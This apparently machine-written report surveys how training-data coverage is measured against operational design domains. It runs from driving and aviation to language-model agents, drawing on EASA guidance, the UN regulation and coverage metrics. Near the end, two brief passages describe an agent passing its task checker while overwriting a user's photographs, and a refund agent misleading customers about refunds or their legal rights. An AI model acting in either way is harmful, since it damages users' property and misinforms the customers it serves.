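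2. For any new condition x it combines the values a₁, a₂, … from all the records into one "affinity", 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…, which always lies between 0 and 1.
3. It counts x as inside the ODD if the affinity reaches a threshold. The threshold comes from records held back for the purpose, and from a stated limit on how often the method may wrongly exclude a valid condition.
4. It checks the result against examples that someone has marked as outside the ODD. If one of them scores too high, the method narrows the bell that contributes most, and repeats this until every marked example is safely out.

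A condition one width away from a single record has an affinity of 0.61. If it is one width away from two records, the affinity is 1 − 0.39², or about 0.85. With a threshold of 0.8, the condition would be inside the ODD only in the second case. The boundary can take any shape, so it can follow connections between parameters that no expert wrote down. Christensen and colleagues tested the method on synthetic problems and on a real aviation case.

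This boundary is useful for the exit rule, because a vehicle can compute its affinity as it drives and react when the value drops. But it is circular as a reference set for coverage, like any list drawn from the data. If the fleet never drove on a snowy night, snowy nights are outside the ODD, even if customers will want to drive in them. The method also merges nearly identical records and ignores how many there were, so one pass through a condition shapes the boundary as much as a thousand. That is sensible for describing where the vehicle has been, but not for judging whether the data there are sufficient. People also still choose the parameters, so if nobody had recorded whether a lane was closed, an open lane and a closed one would be the same point.

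### Adding probabilities

Wiesbrock used the example of cats and dogs to show why proportions matter for a single accuracy figure. He wants the ODD to state how often each situation occurs. His model, which he calls a probabilistically extended ontology, is a structured list of everything the system may meet, with a probability for each cell. His main example is obstacle detection for driverless trains.

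Filling in so many probabilities by hand would be impractical, so Wiesbrock asks only for the overall share of each value and a function describing how one attribute affects another. An algorithm computes the rest. In the usual approach, a Bayesian network, the modeller supplies a table for each attribute with a row for every combination of the attributes it depends on. If visibility depends on four kinds of weather, three kinds of light and four seasons, its table has 48 rows, and adding a fifth kind of weather means estimating 12 more.

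The function is needed because overall shares don't show how often conditions occur together. If 30% of a railway's operating hours are at night and 5% have snow, snowy nights could make up anything from 0% to 5% of the total. A representative test set of 10,000 images would then contain between 0 and 500 images of snowy nights. If snow and darkness were unrelated, the share would be 1.5%, or 150 images. A modeller who knows that snow is more likely in the cold, and that nights are colder, can narrow the range.

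From the finished model, a tester can draw a representative sample, calculate how many tests are enough for a given quality target, and reweight old test results. A developer can check whether the training data are balanced. This goes well beyond a written ODD, which covers both a sunny afternoon and a hailstorm without giving their probabilities. However, the modeller needs a source for the probabilities, and they change when a railway opens a new line or the climate warms. An attribute the modeller never thought of gets no probability, so the scenarios in the unknown row of the ISO 21448 table remain unknown.

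### The UN regulation

The rules that most carmakers will have to meet leave these choices open. A UN forum in Geneva adopted the first international regulation for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that the forum voted twice on identical rules because two treaties with different members govern vehicle standards. Members of the 1958 treaty accept each other's approvals. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 treaty, which has no mutual recognition.

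The 1958 version, Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members on 30 July, and the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, by the end of January 2027. American law does not change automatically. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on work zones and encounters with emergency responders, the two subjects of Waymo's November recalls.

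*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary of the draft by the law firm Sidley, lists what a manufacturer must describe in its ODD: geographic limits, road types and conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting, other road users and traffic. The manufacturer then presents a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. The draft sets no numerical performance requirements.

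In an April 2026 working paper for the accompanying guidance, the European Commission proposed that assessors judge coverage by considering the operating environment, the vehicle's competencies, the types of scenario and compliance with the rules of the road together. It acknowledged in a footnote that none of the four can robustly document coverage alone. So even for a vehicle that only drives, the Commission did not treat the ODD as a sufficient reference set. In another proposal, on testing what the vehicle does when it has to fall back to a safe state, the Commission encouraged manufacturers to justify the number of scenarios they chose. It removed an earlier version's reference to statistical methods for judging sample size.

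The guidance should be ready for adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The drafters postponed a common taxonomy for describing ODDs to a second phase. That phase opens in The Hague on 7 December 2026, with proposals due by January 2029. Until then, two manufacturers could describe the same streets using different attributes, and an authority would have no common set of cells for comparing their data.

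## How is coverage measured when the parameters are known?

Carmakers are still waiting for a common list of attributes, but some aircraft systems already have one because their software takes only a few numbers as input. These systems are therefore the best examples of what full coverage of an operational design domain (ODD) would require.

EASA, the European aviation regulator, wants test data to cover the whole operational design domain (ODD). Its guidance lists the kind of evidence the agency expects to accept for each objective. An applicant can assess whether data are complete by dividing the input space into boxes, with one dimension for each operating parameter, and counting the data points in each box. The guidance doesn't specify how large the boxes should be or how many points each one needs. EASA sets a lower standard for the trained model, asking for performance results that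 cover all *pairs* of ODD parameters.

Research for EASA has not settled how to measure coverage. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) describes two years of trials on aviation tasks, including avoiding drone collisions and detecting damage on aircraft. None of the methods measured completeness directly, and all needed expert analysis. EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of its guidance in June, which adds further AI techniques and more advanced automation, and took comments until 12 August.

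### A collision-avoidance system, cell by cell

VerticalCAS is a system under development that advises pilots how to change their vertical speed when another aircraft comes near. Stefani and colleagues used it to work through a complete coverage calculation. Five variables describe each moment of an encounter:

| Variable | Range | Bins at first | Bins kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude of the other aircraft | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
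| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | Nine possible values | 9 | 1 |

The first set of bins gives 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 cells. Each altitude bin spans 30 feet.

Stefani and colleagues first give two of the variables a single bin each. They drop the previous advisory because it is there to stop the advice from switching back and forth and doesn't describe where the aircraft are. They drop the other aircraft's vertical speed because that aircraft flies level in all their scenarios. That leaves 192,000 cells.

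They then apply two constraints from the aircraft's motion. A near collision requires the altitude gap to shrink to 100 feet by the time of closest approach. If the other aircraft stays level, the gap can close no faster than 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53.3 feet per second. With τ seconds left, the largest gap that can still end in a near collision is therefore

h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3 τ) feet.

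The limit is 633 feet at 10 seconds and reaches 1,500 feet at about 26 seconds, after which it excludes nothing. This constraint removes about a fifth of the cells. The second excludes encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically, and halves the number of remaining cells to 76,416.

The coverage ratio is

r = (required cells with at least one data point) ÷ (all required cells),

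and Stefani and colleagues accept only r = 1. They tried the calculation on 1.97 million rows of data from their own earlier simulations, which they had not designed for coverage. The rows fell into 2,001 of the 76,416 cells, so coverage was 2.62%. Before the motion constraints it had been 3.36%, with 6,455 of 192,000 cells occupied. It dropped because more than two-thirds of the occupied cells were ones that the constraints then excluded. Each occupied cell held about 300 rows on average, so the sheer size of the dataset was a poor guide to its coverage.

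The more useful output is a list of the 74,415 missing cells. Each cell describes an encounter that a simulator can run, such as another aircraft 600 feet above, a climb of 1,100 feet per minute, and 20 seconds to go. Engineers can keep running missing encounters until the list is empty. They could not do that with recordings of real flights, because they cannot arrange near collisions to record.

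### How much of the reduction is physics?

Most of the reduction in the number of cells comes from giving two variables one bin each, which divides the number by 288. The motion constraints divide it by about 2.5. Readers can check the motion constraints with simple arithmetic, but using one bin for a variable rests on a judgement about whether that variable matters, and the choice for each variable is open to dispute.

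The system's advice depends partly on its previous advisory, so the same positions and speeds can produce different advice. With one bin for all nine values of the previous advisory, a dataset could fill every cell without containing an encounter in which an advisory was already active. Real intruder aircraft also climb and descend. If both aircraft can do so at the full rate, the gap can close twice as fast, and the altitude limit excludes nothing after about 13 seconds. Restoring the 32 bins also brings the cell count before constraints back to 6,144,000. Stefani and colleagues explain how to adjust the limit for an aircraft that manoeuvres, and present the study as a compact proof of concept. But the 76,416 cells are complete only for encounters with a level intruder, and a certification authority would presumably want encounters with climbing and descending intruders covered too.

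The criterion also counts a cell as covered if it contains a single data point. The system could give good advice at that point and bad advice ten feet higher. Stefani and colleagues call coverage "necessary but not sufficient" for safety, and they explain why by borrowing from software testing. A test reveals a fault only if it runs the faulty part, the fault corrupts the program's state, and the corruption reaches the output. Putting a data point in a cell meets only the first of these conditions. They add that covering the inputs evenly doesn't guarantee even coverage of a network's internal representation, where two similar inputs may be far apart.

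### Pairs and triples

With k attributes of v values each, there are v^k full combinations, so each extra attribute multiplies the count by v. Twenty attributes of five values each give about 9.5 × 10^13 combinations. At one data item per second, covering each combination once would take about three million years.

Combinatorial testing, a method from software engineering, avoids this by counting small groups of attribute values. There are C(k, t) ways to choose t attributes out of k, and each choice has v^t combinations of values:

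| Group | Calculation for 20 attributes of 5 values | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs (t = 2) | 190 × 25 | 4,750 |
| Triples (t = 3) | 1,140 × 125 | 142,500 |
| All 20 attributes | 5^20 | about 9.5 × 10^13 |

Cody and colleagues write the t-way coverage of a dataset D as

CC_t(D) = |D_t| ÷ |U_t|,

where D_t is the set of t-way combinations that appear in the data and U_t is the set of all valid ones. Coverage rises quickly because a single item with 20 attributes contains 190 pairs. No dataset can contain all 4,750 pairs in fewer than 25 items, and with 20 attributes it takes more than that, but still far fewer than 4,750. Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, give a small example of a computer system with 34 valid configurations, where nine tests include every valid pair.

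The saving depends on the assumption, stated in *TestifAI* (2026), that most failures need only a few factors to coincide. There is evidence for this in ordinary software. Qin and colleagues cite analyses of fault reports in which testing all pairs would have detected over 70% of faults, and testing all triples about 90%. In another study they cite, nearly all faults could be found with groups of six.

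In collision avoidance, testing every pair of values can miss dangerous combinations of three. Suppose the other aircraft flies level 600 feet above, the pilot climbs at 1,800 feet per minute, and closest approach is 20 seconds away. The pilot's aircraft climbs exactly 600 feet in that time. A test set could contain each pair of these values in a separate encounter and still omit the encounter that combines all three and ends in a collision. The five original variables have only 19,280 pairs of bins, compared with 55 million cells, but covering every pair doesn't guarantee covering the dangerous triples. If an applicant used pairs alone to meet EASA's requirement for the trained model, the results could leave out the encounters in which the system is needed to prevent a collision.

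The meaning of "all pairs" also depends on what the tester treats as one attribute. *M³-Test* (2026) raises this issue for models that answer questions about pictures, where testers alter both the picture and the question. Suppose there are five kinds of alteration for each, at three strengths. A tester who treats the altered picture as one attribute with 15 values, and the altered question as another, needs 225 tests to reach 100% two-way coverage. A tester who treats kind and strength as separate attributes has four attributes and can also report 100% two-way coverage, with only 25 well-chosen tests.

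### Comparing training data with data from use

Both t-way coverage and the full cell count need a list of all valid combinations. The set-difference version replaces that list with a second dataset. If T is data from testing or use and S is the training data, the measure is

SDCC_t(T, S) = |T_t \ S_t| ÷ |T_t|,

which is the share of combinations in T that never occur in S. Zero means the training data contain every combination seen in use, and one means they contain none. Suppose a month of road recordings includes all 33 pairs from the pedestrian example. The invented training set contains 25 of them at least once, so the measure is 8 ÷ 33, or 24%. This no longer depends on anyone's guess about which combinations can occur. But it tells engineers only about combinations that have already occurred in T, and one image is again enough to remove a pair from the list of gaps.

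Swapping the two datasets changes the answer, which turned out to matter in the experiments with rotated handwritten digits. Cody and colleagues calculated the measure for pairs in both directions between the upright training digits and the rotated ones:

| Rotation | Accuracy | Pairs in upright digits missing from rotated ones | Pairs in rotated digits missing from upright ones |
|---|---|---|---|
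| 0° | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| 15° | 95% | 4% | 7% |
| 30° | 75% | 6% | 5% |
| 45° | 44% | 9% | 10% |
| 60° | 27% | 15% | 7% |
| 75° | 20% | 25% | 7% |
| 90° | 17% | 28% | 9% |

The last column measures how much of what the system meets is absent from its training data, which is what a safety assessor would want to know. It barely changes between 15 and 90 degrees, while accuracy falls sharply. The measure that does follow accuracy counts the training combinations that are absent from the new data. Even that result is weaker evidence than it looks, because rotation affects both that count and accuracy, and the angle alone would have predicted the errors just as well.

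### Do better-covered data make better models?

Cody and colleagues also compared two networks, one trained on 9,000 digits rotated by 15 degrees and the other on 12,000 digits at 0, 15 and 30 degrees. Both classified 99% of new digits at 15 degrees correctly. On 30,000 digits at 30, 45 and 60 degrees, the second network classified about 85% correctly overall, against 73% for the first. Its training set left 232 of those images uncovered, compared with 1,337 for the first network's. However, the second network had a third more training data and had been trained on one of the three test angles. Either could account for much of the difference in accuracy. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) cites an earlier study that also found better performance with greater coverage.

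Filling the gaps directly worked badly. When Cody and colleagues trained the upright-digit network further on only the images with missing combinations, it did not improve. When they mixed 50 or 100 such images into a random sample, the network learned more slowly and reached a lower maximum accuracy than with the random sample alone. Drawing images from the whole region around each gap helped. They attribute this to isolated odd examples distorting the network's boundary between digits. A developer who adds a handful of images to each empty cell to reach 100% coverage could therefore make the system worse on average, although it might still improve on the rare cases.

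Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error*, moved beyond digits to six small public datasets on subjects such as wine, rice and breast cancer. They trained three kinds of classifier on each dataset, split the test items into those the classifier got right and those it got wrong, and measured how many combinations from the training data were missing from each group. The two groups differed in nearly every case, which they take as evidence that the measure can anticipate errors. Group size is a simpler explanation for at least part of this difference. An accurate classifier makes few errors, so the group it got wrong is small, and a small group will lack more combinations than a large one whatever it contains. That would also explain why the difference grew as the classifiers became more accurate.

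Results varied widely between datasets. To reduce this variation, Cody and Freeman first transformed the attributes mathematically so that items of different classes lay further apart. In 10 of 18 comparisons, at least one transformation widened the difference between the groups. In five, the best transformation had no significant effect, and in three, all on the rice data, even the best one narrowed the difference. The drawback of this method is that the new attributes are abstract coordinates, so an inspector can no longer use them to ask for a recognizable kind of data, such as more images of snow.

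The evidence is firmer for conventional software. Qin and colleagues compared 295,624 test sets across eight open-source projects and found that coverage of value combinations was a valid predictor of how many faults a test set would detect. Neural networks have no equally reliable measure. Some researchers have counted how many of a network's internal units a test set activates, but *M³-Test* cites later work in which raising that number did not reliably expose more defects.

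### Searching for the largest gaps

A low percentage doesn't show an engineer where to collect data, and a list of 74,415 empty cells is too long to read. Asudeh and colleagues instead look for the most general combinations that a dataset lacks. They write each combination as a pattern that can leave some attributes open, such as "night, any weather, over 50 m". A pattern is uncovered if fewer items match it than the user's threshold requires. An uncovered pattern is maximal if every more general version of it is covered.

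In the pedestrian data, 21 of the 36 cells fall short of 30 images. Nine maximal uncovered patterns account for all of them:

- rain, fog or snow at dusk, and the same three at night, whatever the distance (six patterns)
- night over 50 m, in any weather
- fog over 50 m, in any light
- snow over 50 m, in any light.

An algorithm can find the maximal uncovered patterns without checking every pattern. It starts from the pattern with every attribute unspecified and fills in one attribute at a time. Specifying another attribute can never increase the number of matching items, so once a pattern falls below the threshold, the algorithm can skip all more specific versions of it. This pruning is essential with 20 attributes of five values each, which produce about 3.7 × 10^15 patterns. It doesn't fully solve the growth problem, because the number of maximal uncovered patterns can itself grow exponentially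 with the number of attributes.

The same list helps the makers plan which images to collect, since one new image can count towards several patterns. An image of a snowy night with a pedestrian 60 metres away counts towards three of the nine. The makers could cover all nine with 180 images of pedestrians more than 50 metres away, 30 for each combination of dusk or night with rain, fog or snow. Two-way coverage would then rise from 73% to 100%. The detector would still have no training image of anyone close to the car on a rainy night, and full coverage would be only 58%.

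### Hulls, balls and densities

Dividing a continuous quantity into bins is always a little arbitrary, so some researchers treat each data item as a point in space and measure the region that the points occupy. Stefani and colleagues summarise the faults that Hirschle and colleagues found in two such measures:

- The convex hull is the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points. Its boundary is clear, but it ignores how densely the points fill the inside, and it becomes expensive to compute with many parameters. For example, a detector with images of pedestrians at 5 and 100 metres, and none between, would have a hull that spans the whole range.
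- Another measure places a ball around every point and adds up the volume. The result depends heavily on the radius, and it can come out above 100%.

Hirschle and colleagues prefer kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on every data point and adds the bumps together, so the estimated density is low where there is little data. This method handles many parameters better than the hull does. But someone still has to choose the width of the bumps, and wide ones will hide a real gap. Someone also has to choose the density below which a region counts as a gap, which again requires deciding how much data is enough.

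EASA's guidance mentions principal component analysis as a less demanding method for a first look. This method projects the data onto two or three dimensions so that a person can look for clusters and empty areas. But a projection can hide a gap, just as a hollow ball casts the same shadow as a solid one.

### What every method takes for granted

All these methods require someone to describe the data first. Cell counts and t-way coverage need a finite set of values for each attribute. The geometric measures don't need bins, but they do need numbers that have stated limits and meaningful distances between them. Stefani and colleagues restrict their method to parameters that are continuous or have a natural order. Time of day qualifies because engineers can convert it into a level of light, but a category with no natural order, such as the type of another aircraft, needs separate treatment.

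Every item also needs a correct label for every attribute. In VerticalCAS, a simulator writes the altitude and speed into each row, so nobody has to add them. For a million photographs with 20 attributes, people or another model have to supply 20 million labels, and their mistakes can make the data appear to cover cases they don't. The pedestrian data contain 1,500 images of distant pedestrians on clear days and none on snowy days. If annotators mistook 2% of those images for snow, the empty cell would appear to contain 30 images and would pass the coverage check.

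The hardest condition to check is whether the ODD names the right attributes. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai et al., 2023) uses "novelty" for data that lie inside an ODD as written but would lie outside it if the description had included one more parameter. For example, if the ODD for a take-off system lists only altitude and airspeed, a take-off with ice on the wings could fall in a well-filled cell, and no measure of cells, pairs or densities would reveal the problem until an engineer added ice to the list.

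## Can a language model or an agent be given an operational design domain?

The developer of a general language model has no list of operating conditions to start from, because the same model may get a question about aircraft icing, a tenancy dispute or a knitting pattern. The engineers who forgot ice on the wings at least had a list that included altitude and airspeed. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), published by the security company Trail of Bits and released again as a preprint in 2026, proposes a way to write such a list for AI. It takes the operational design domain (ODD) from driving and replaces roads and weather with five categories meant for AI systems of any kind.

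### Khlaaf's five categories

| Category | Some of its values | What it tells a developer about inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | Human health, law, finance (17 examples) | The subject, very broadly |
| Users and agents | End user, person the model makes decisions about, human reviewer | Who writes and who is affected |
| Vector | Training data, source code, interface | Little, since it locates the fault |
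| Protected characteristics | Age, disability, language, race (19 examples) | Which groups the data should include |
| Assets | Computing power, money, staff | Little, since it names what harm could damage |

An assessor chooses one application and one level of the system, such as its training or its source code. The assessor then considers what could go wrong in combinations of the categories and writes a row for each hazard. One of Khlaaf's rows concerns a skin-cancer classifier used on non-white skin. The application is human health, the vector is training data, the characteristic is race, and the likely effect is that the classifier misses cancers. The assessor also rates each hazard's severity and likelihood, in this case as "critical" and "probable". The team then reduces the risk and rates it again, until no unacceptable risk remains. Khlaaf does not specify how to estimate the likelihoods,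 which she regards as an unsolved problem for AI systems.

Her reason is that most auditors examine a model's general properties without specifying its intended use. She writes that this has made evaluating the risk of general models "intractable due to the sheer number of applications". A developer who wants to deploy a model in several domains therefore needs a separate risk assessment for each intended use. She compares this to aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle.

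A general assistant would need a very large number of assessments, because the company selling it intends it for almost everything and Khlaaf's 17 domains each cover thousands of uses. Khlaaf responds that an authority doesn't have to solve this general problem first. It can approve the use that someone has assessed and withhold approval from the others. This works when an institution such as a hospital or a bank decides how the model is used on the people it affects, because the institution can be held accountable for that use. It works badly for a chat window, where the user chooses the use after the assessment is over.

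### From a hazard to a data requirement

Khlaaf designed the categories for finding hazards, and as they stand they don't make a reference set for training data. Someone could count the training documents for each of the 323 pairs of 17 applications and 19 protected characteristics. But the pair "law, language" would include both a Polish parking fine and an asylum appeal in Tigrinya, so its count could be high even if the data contained no such appeals.

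Before anyone could count images against the skin cancer row, the developers would have to replace race with something an annotator can see in a photograph, perhaps six bands of skin tone. They would also have to add the other things that change the picture, such as the kind of skin mark and the kind of camera. With eight kinds of mark, chosen by a dermatologist, and three kinds of camera, there would be 6 × 8 × 3 = 144 cells. At 200 images per cell, the figure used for the shuttle, they would need 28,800 images.

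Still, the hazard analysis made the most important contribution by putting skin tone on the list at all. A method that makes people look for missing attributes is useful even if it supplies no numbers.

### Assessing the model before anyone has chosen a use

Developers of the largest models mostly assess what a model can do, such as help someone make a biological weapon or automate a cyberattack, before anyone has settled on a use. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this "upstream" safety. "Downstream" safety, the traditional kind, assesses a product in the setting where people will use it. For example, a humanoid robot in a care home has to limit its force around frail residents who move unpredictably. In a factory, the same robot mainly endangers the maintenance staff, who need a reliable way to switch off its autonomy.

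There are good reasons not to rely on downstream assessment alone. Someone who wants a weapon will not submit their intended use for approval. Sector authorities also oversee only their own sector. McDermid and colleagues point out that a maritime agency lacks the powers and capacity to deal with risks beyond shipping, although one model's failure might disrupt the booking systems for every kind of transport at once. They add that two "different" models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations. A hospital that uses one model to check another's answers would not discover these shared limitations through its own risk assessment.

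But assessing a component without its context is hard even for simple machinery. The car-safety standard ISO 26262 allows engineers to analyse a part separately from a particular vehicle, and one of the three authors advised on such an analysis for an electric motor. A manufacturer might fit one motor to each wheel, or one to the rear axle and one to each front wheel, or drive only the rear wheels. Analysing all the arrangements was more complex than analysing one actual car. A language model has far more possible arrangements than a motor, and an upstream reference set for its training data would have to include them all. Upstream frameworks avoid this by listing dangerous capabilities, but such a list, like the 31 risks in China's standard, doesn't help decide what the training data should contain.

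McDermid and colleagues want to connect the two kinds of work. Upstream teams would describe general ways models go wrong, called deviation classes, such as distribution shift. Downstream engineers would then ask how each class could affect their product. For a car that moves from France to Germany, they would ask whether the road signs differ, whether signs that look alike mean the same thing, and whether the signs are the same size, since size affects how far away the car can detect them.

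Developers could report data gaps in the same way. A model's developer might report that its corpus contains very little medical text in Maltese, and a hospital in Valletta could work out whether that matters. However, the developer would need to know about the gap, and McDermid and colleagues call their own idea speculative. Engineers can usually say what a conventional machine is deviating from because its task is narrow, but it is less clear what "deviation" means for a model with no particular task.

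Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) report in *What's Your Context* that general-purpose models already appear in clinical chat assistants and in software that explains an autonomous car's decisions as it drives. Engineers who build on a closed-source model in such settings have to argue that it is safe even though they can't examine how its developer made it.

### Very small domains, each with a guard

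Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, assume that nobody will understand a learned component well enough to trust it with anything critical. They rely instead on a guard, a simpler piece of conventional software that watches the system and can override it. A single guard for all situations has to be crude. For example, a car that brakes hard whenever its radar detects something ahead will often brake unnecessarily.

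They therefore suggest dividing the ODD into "micro-ODDs", each with its own guard. In traffic, the guard could be forward-looking radar connected to the emergency brake. On a highway, cameras could look further ahead, and the guard would only need to adjust the speed. A detector recognises which micro-ODD the car is in and switches to the right guard.

This would make safety depend less on a coverage claim. If the guard stops unsafe actions whatever the model does, a gap in the training data leads to a failed task or an unnecessary stop rather than an injury. That matters particularly for developers who build on a language model they have bought. As Bloomfield and Rushby note, such developers cannot gain assurance by choosing the training data carefully.

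The detector is the weak point. Bloomfield and Rushby think a car's detector has a simple enough task that it might not need AI. But a detector for text has to distinguish a nurse's question about a dose from a novelist's, which takes another language model with its own training data. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the same problem in driving, where a guard that relies on the main system's perception of the road cannot protect a pedestrian that system missed.

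An agent can avoid this problem, because the guard can check actions and ignore words. A bank transfer has an amount, a recipient and a currency, whatever conversation led up to it. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) divides agents by the scope of the tasks they support. Some are general-purpose agents, such as Claude Code, which can edit files, run commands and use the internet, and others are confined to one domain. The paper's guardrails, which are explicit rules instead of a model's judgement, are for the second group. In *Agentic Problem Frames*, Park (2026) proposes giving each domain agent an "Agentic Job Description", a formal specification of its boundaries, its operating context and the criteria for judging its work. Park offers worked scenarios as conceptual proof, so there are no failure rates yet to show how much such a document helps.

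### Taking the list from what people already do

A developer who can't predict how a model will be used can at least study how people already use it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published studies that sort large samples of ChatGPT and Claude conversations into categories of use. These categories and their frequencies could serve as a reference set. For example, a developer could compare tax questions' share of conversations with their share of the post-training data, which would check representativeness as well as coverage.

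The records have gaps of their own, however:

- They contain only past requests. People who found that last year's model couldn't read a building plan stopped asking, so the log is thinnest where the model was weakest. A training set that follows the log will stay thin there too.
- They miss rare requests. Suppose people make a certain kind of request once in two million conversations. A random sample of one million has about a 61% chance of containing no example of it. A service that handles a billion conversations a month would still get 500.
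- They omit private ones. A company that has promised business customers not to analyse their data has to leave those conversations out, and they may include the uses with the most at stake. Researchers who protect privacy by reporting only large groups also lose the small ones.

The categories are also coarse. "Help with writing" includes both condolence letters and ransom notes. Finer categories would separate them, but many would contain too few people for their figures to be published.

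Official statistics offer another ready-made list. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025), a survey, suggests organising agents' tasks in a hierarchy based on the North American Industry Classification System, which ranges from broad sectors such as education to specific industries such as web hosting. This would include industries whose workers have never used a chatbot. But the system classifies what businesses do, and individual tasks are smaller. Chasing an unpaid invoice, for example, happens in nearly every industry. Tasks can also fit in several categories. The survey would place one study of household agents under object manipulation and another under navigation, but a robot that fetches a cup from the kitchen does both. Two people who sorted the same training data could therefore report different coverage.

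### What an agent's training set lists

Some agent developers already publish a list of the domains their training data covers and count the samples in each. In *CUA-Master*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that operates a computer by clicking, typing and running commands. Their taxonomy has 8 domains, 36 subdomains and more than 650 applications. Business and administration has the largest share of the 127,000 training samples, at 18.4%, and science and research has the smallest, at 9.4%. This breakdown is far more specific than most descriptions of training data.

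To build the set, Yu and colleagues searched YouTube, TikTok and Bilibili for tutorials on each application, and had a model turn the suitable videos into tasks with step-by-step demonstrations. This also takes the list from observed use, though tutorials show what people choose to teach. They acknowledge that the tasks from the videos give "limited coverage of the combinatorial space" of computer operations, so they broke the tasks into reusable pieces, such as one operation in one program, and combined the pieces into new tasks.

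Even so, counting applications leaves out much of what an agent encounters. If each sample involved just one application, each application would have an average of about 195 samples. But 650 applications can also be combined into 210,925 pairs and about 45.6 million sets of three. An agent that copies figures from an email into a spreadsheet and then into an invoice is using one of those sets of three.

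The state of each application also matters. Yu and colleagues varied the computers by removing random programs and rearranging the desktop, which gave them over 100 environments. A list of applications would not distinguish between an email program with an expired password, one with a full mailbox, and one with a half-written draft addressed to the wrong person.

Long sequences are under-represented for a more mechanical reason. A demonstration enters the training set only if the agent that records it finishes the task. Yu and colleagues measured how often that happened, and compared their method, which resumes from a saved point after an error, with one that starts again from the beginning:

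| Pieces combined | Applications involved | Finished, restarting each time | Finished, resuming from a saved point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 74.0% | 95.4% |
| 20 | 1 | 31.5% | 83.7% |
| 20 | 3 | 19.3% | 56.9% |
| 20 | 5 | 1.9% | 32.8% |
| 50 | 8 | 0.0% | 18.7% |

Their method is clearly better. But if they attempted equal numbers of the easiest and hardest tasks, they would still end up with five times as many demonstrations of the easiest. They also cut the mistakes out of each demonstration, so the agent rarely sees how to recover from them. The last stage of training partly makes up for this by having the agent learn from its own attempts at about 12,000 tasks.

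Side effects are the hardest to list. Each task comes with a program that checks whether the agent achieved the goal. An agent could fill in a spreadsheet perfectly but overwrite somebody's photographs, and it would still pass unless the program also checked the photographs. This does no harm in training, where the computers are disposable copies, but a customer would lose real photographs.

The published shares are also a poor guide to results. Creative production has the second-largest share of the training data, 16.5%, yet the agent scored 29.4 out of 100 on creative tasks in the benchmark OSWorld 2.0. It scored 44.7 on research and education, although science and research has the smallest share. However, each score comes from only 22 tasks, and the benchmark's categories don't exactly match those of the training data.

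### An agent that handles refunds

A narrower agent is a fairer test of whether an ODD is possible. Suppose an online shop sells kitchen equipment and builds an agent, on a bought-in language model, to handle refunds. The shop might describe the agent's domain like this:

| Part of the domain | What the shop lists | Can the shop close it? |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Refund, exchange, cancellation, order status, complaint | No, customers write what they like |
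| Tools | Look up an order, read the returns policy, issue a refund, send a message, pass the case to staff | Yes, the agent has no others |
| Permissions | Up to €50 alone, up to €200 with staff approval, never more than the customer paid | Yes, the payment software enforces them |
| Account states | Unpaid, paid, shipped, delivered, returned or refunded; paid by card, bank transfer or gift card | Mostly, though records can be wrong or out of date |

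Sorting the orders into three price bands gives 5 requests × 6 order states × 3 ways of paying × 3 bands = 270 cells. The shop could count how many of its past conversations fall into each cell. It should keep some cells that look absurd, because customers do ask for refunds on orders they never paid for. The count would describe only the shop's own training and test data, not the language model's pretraining corpus, which the shop has never seen.

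Restricting the agent's tools shortens the list and also lets the shop enforce rules on how they are used. Ten calls in a row, each to one of five tools, can make 5^10 sequences, or nearly ten million, and no shop will collect examples of them all. But before each refund, the payment software can check that the order exists, that the agent has looked it up, that nobody has refunded it already and that the amount is within the limit. These checks apply to every sequence, so the shop can use them instead of coverage to prevent this one kind of harm.

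*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong et al., 2026) describes such limits formally. It defines an agent's ODD as a certified subset of the possible states of the world, with physical, perceptual, contextual, governance and social dimensions. Within the ODD, an "autonomy envelope" (L, Π, H) sets how much the agent may do. L is its level of autonomy, Π is the set of permitted actions and tools, and H is the longest it may run before a checkpoint. For the shop, L could be "alone below €50", Π the five tools, and H ten actions.

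They also argue that a single check at one moment can't be enough, because the necessary information arrives in stages. The shop's software can reject a €500 refund before looking up the order, but it can detect an earlier refund only after looking it up. Their main example, a robot that brings water to care-home residents, needs a third check that runs continuously while the robot moves.

The customer's message is still open-ended. Suppose someone writes, "The blender caught fire and burned my son's hand. I want my money back." The order was delivered, the customer paid €45 by card, and the message falls into a cell with hundreds of examples. Nobody had listed injuries as an attribute, just as with ice, so the agent refunds the €45 without breaking any rules and the shop keeps selling the blender.

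The agent's outgoing messages are open-ended too. It can promise a refund that the payment software will later block, or wrongly tell a customer that the law doesn't support their claim. It needs only the messaging tool to do either. A limit on payments doesn't prevent wrongful refusals.

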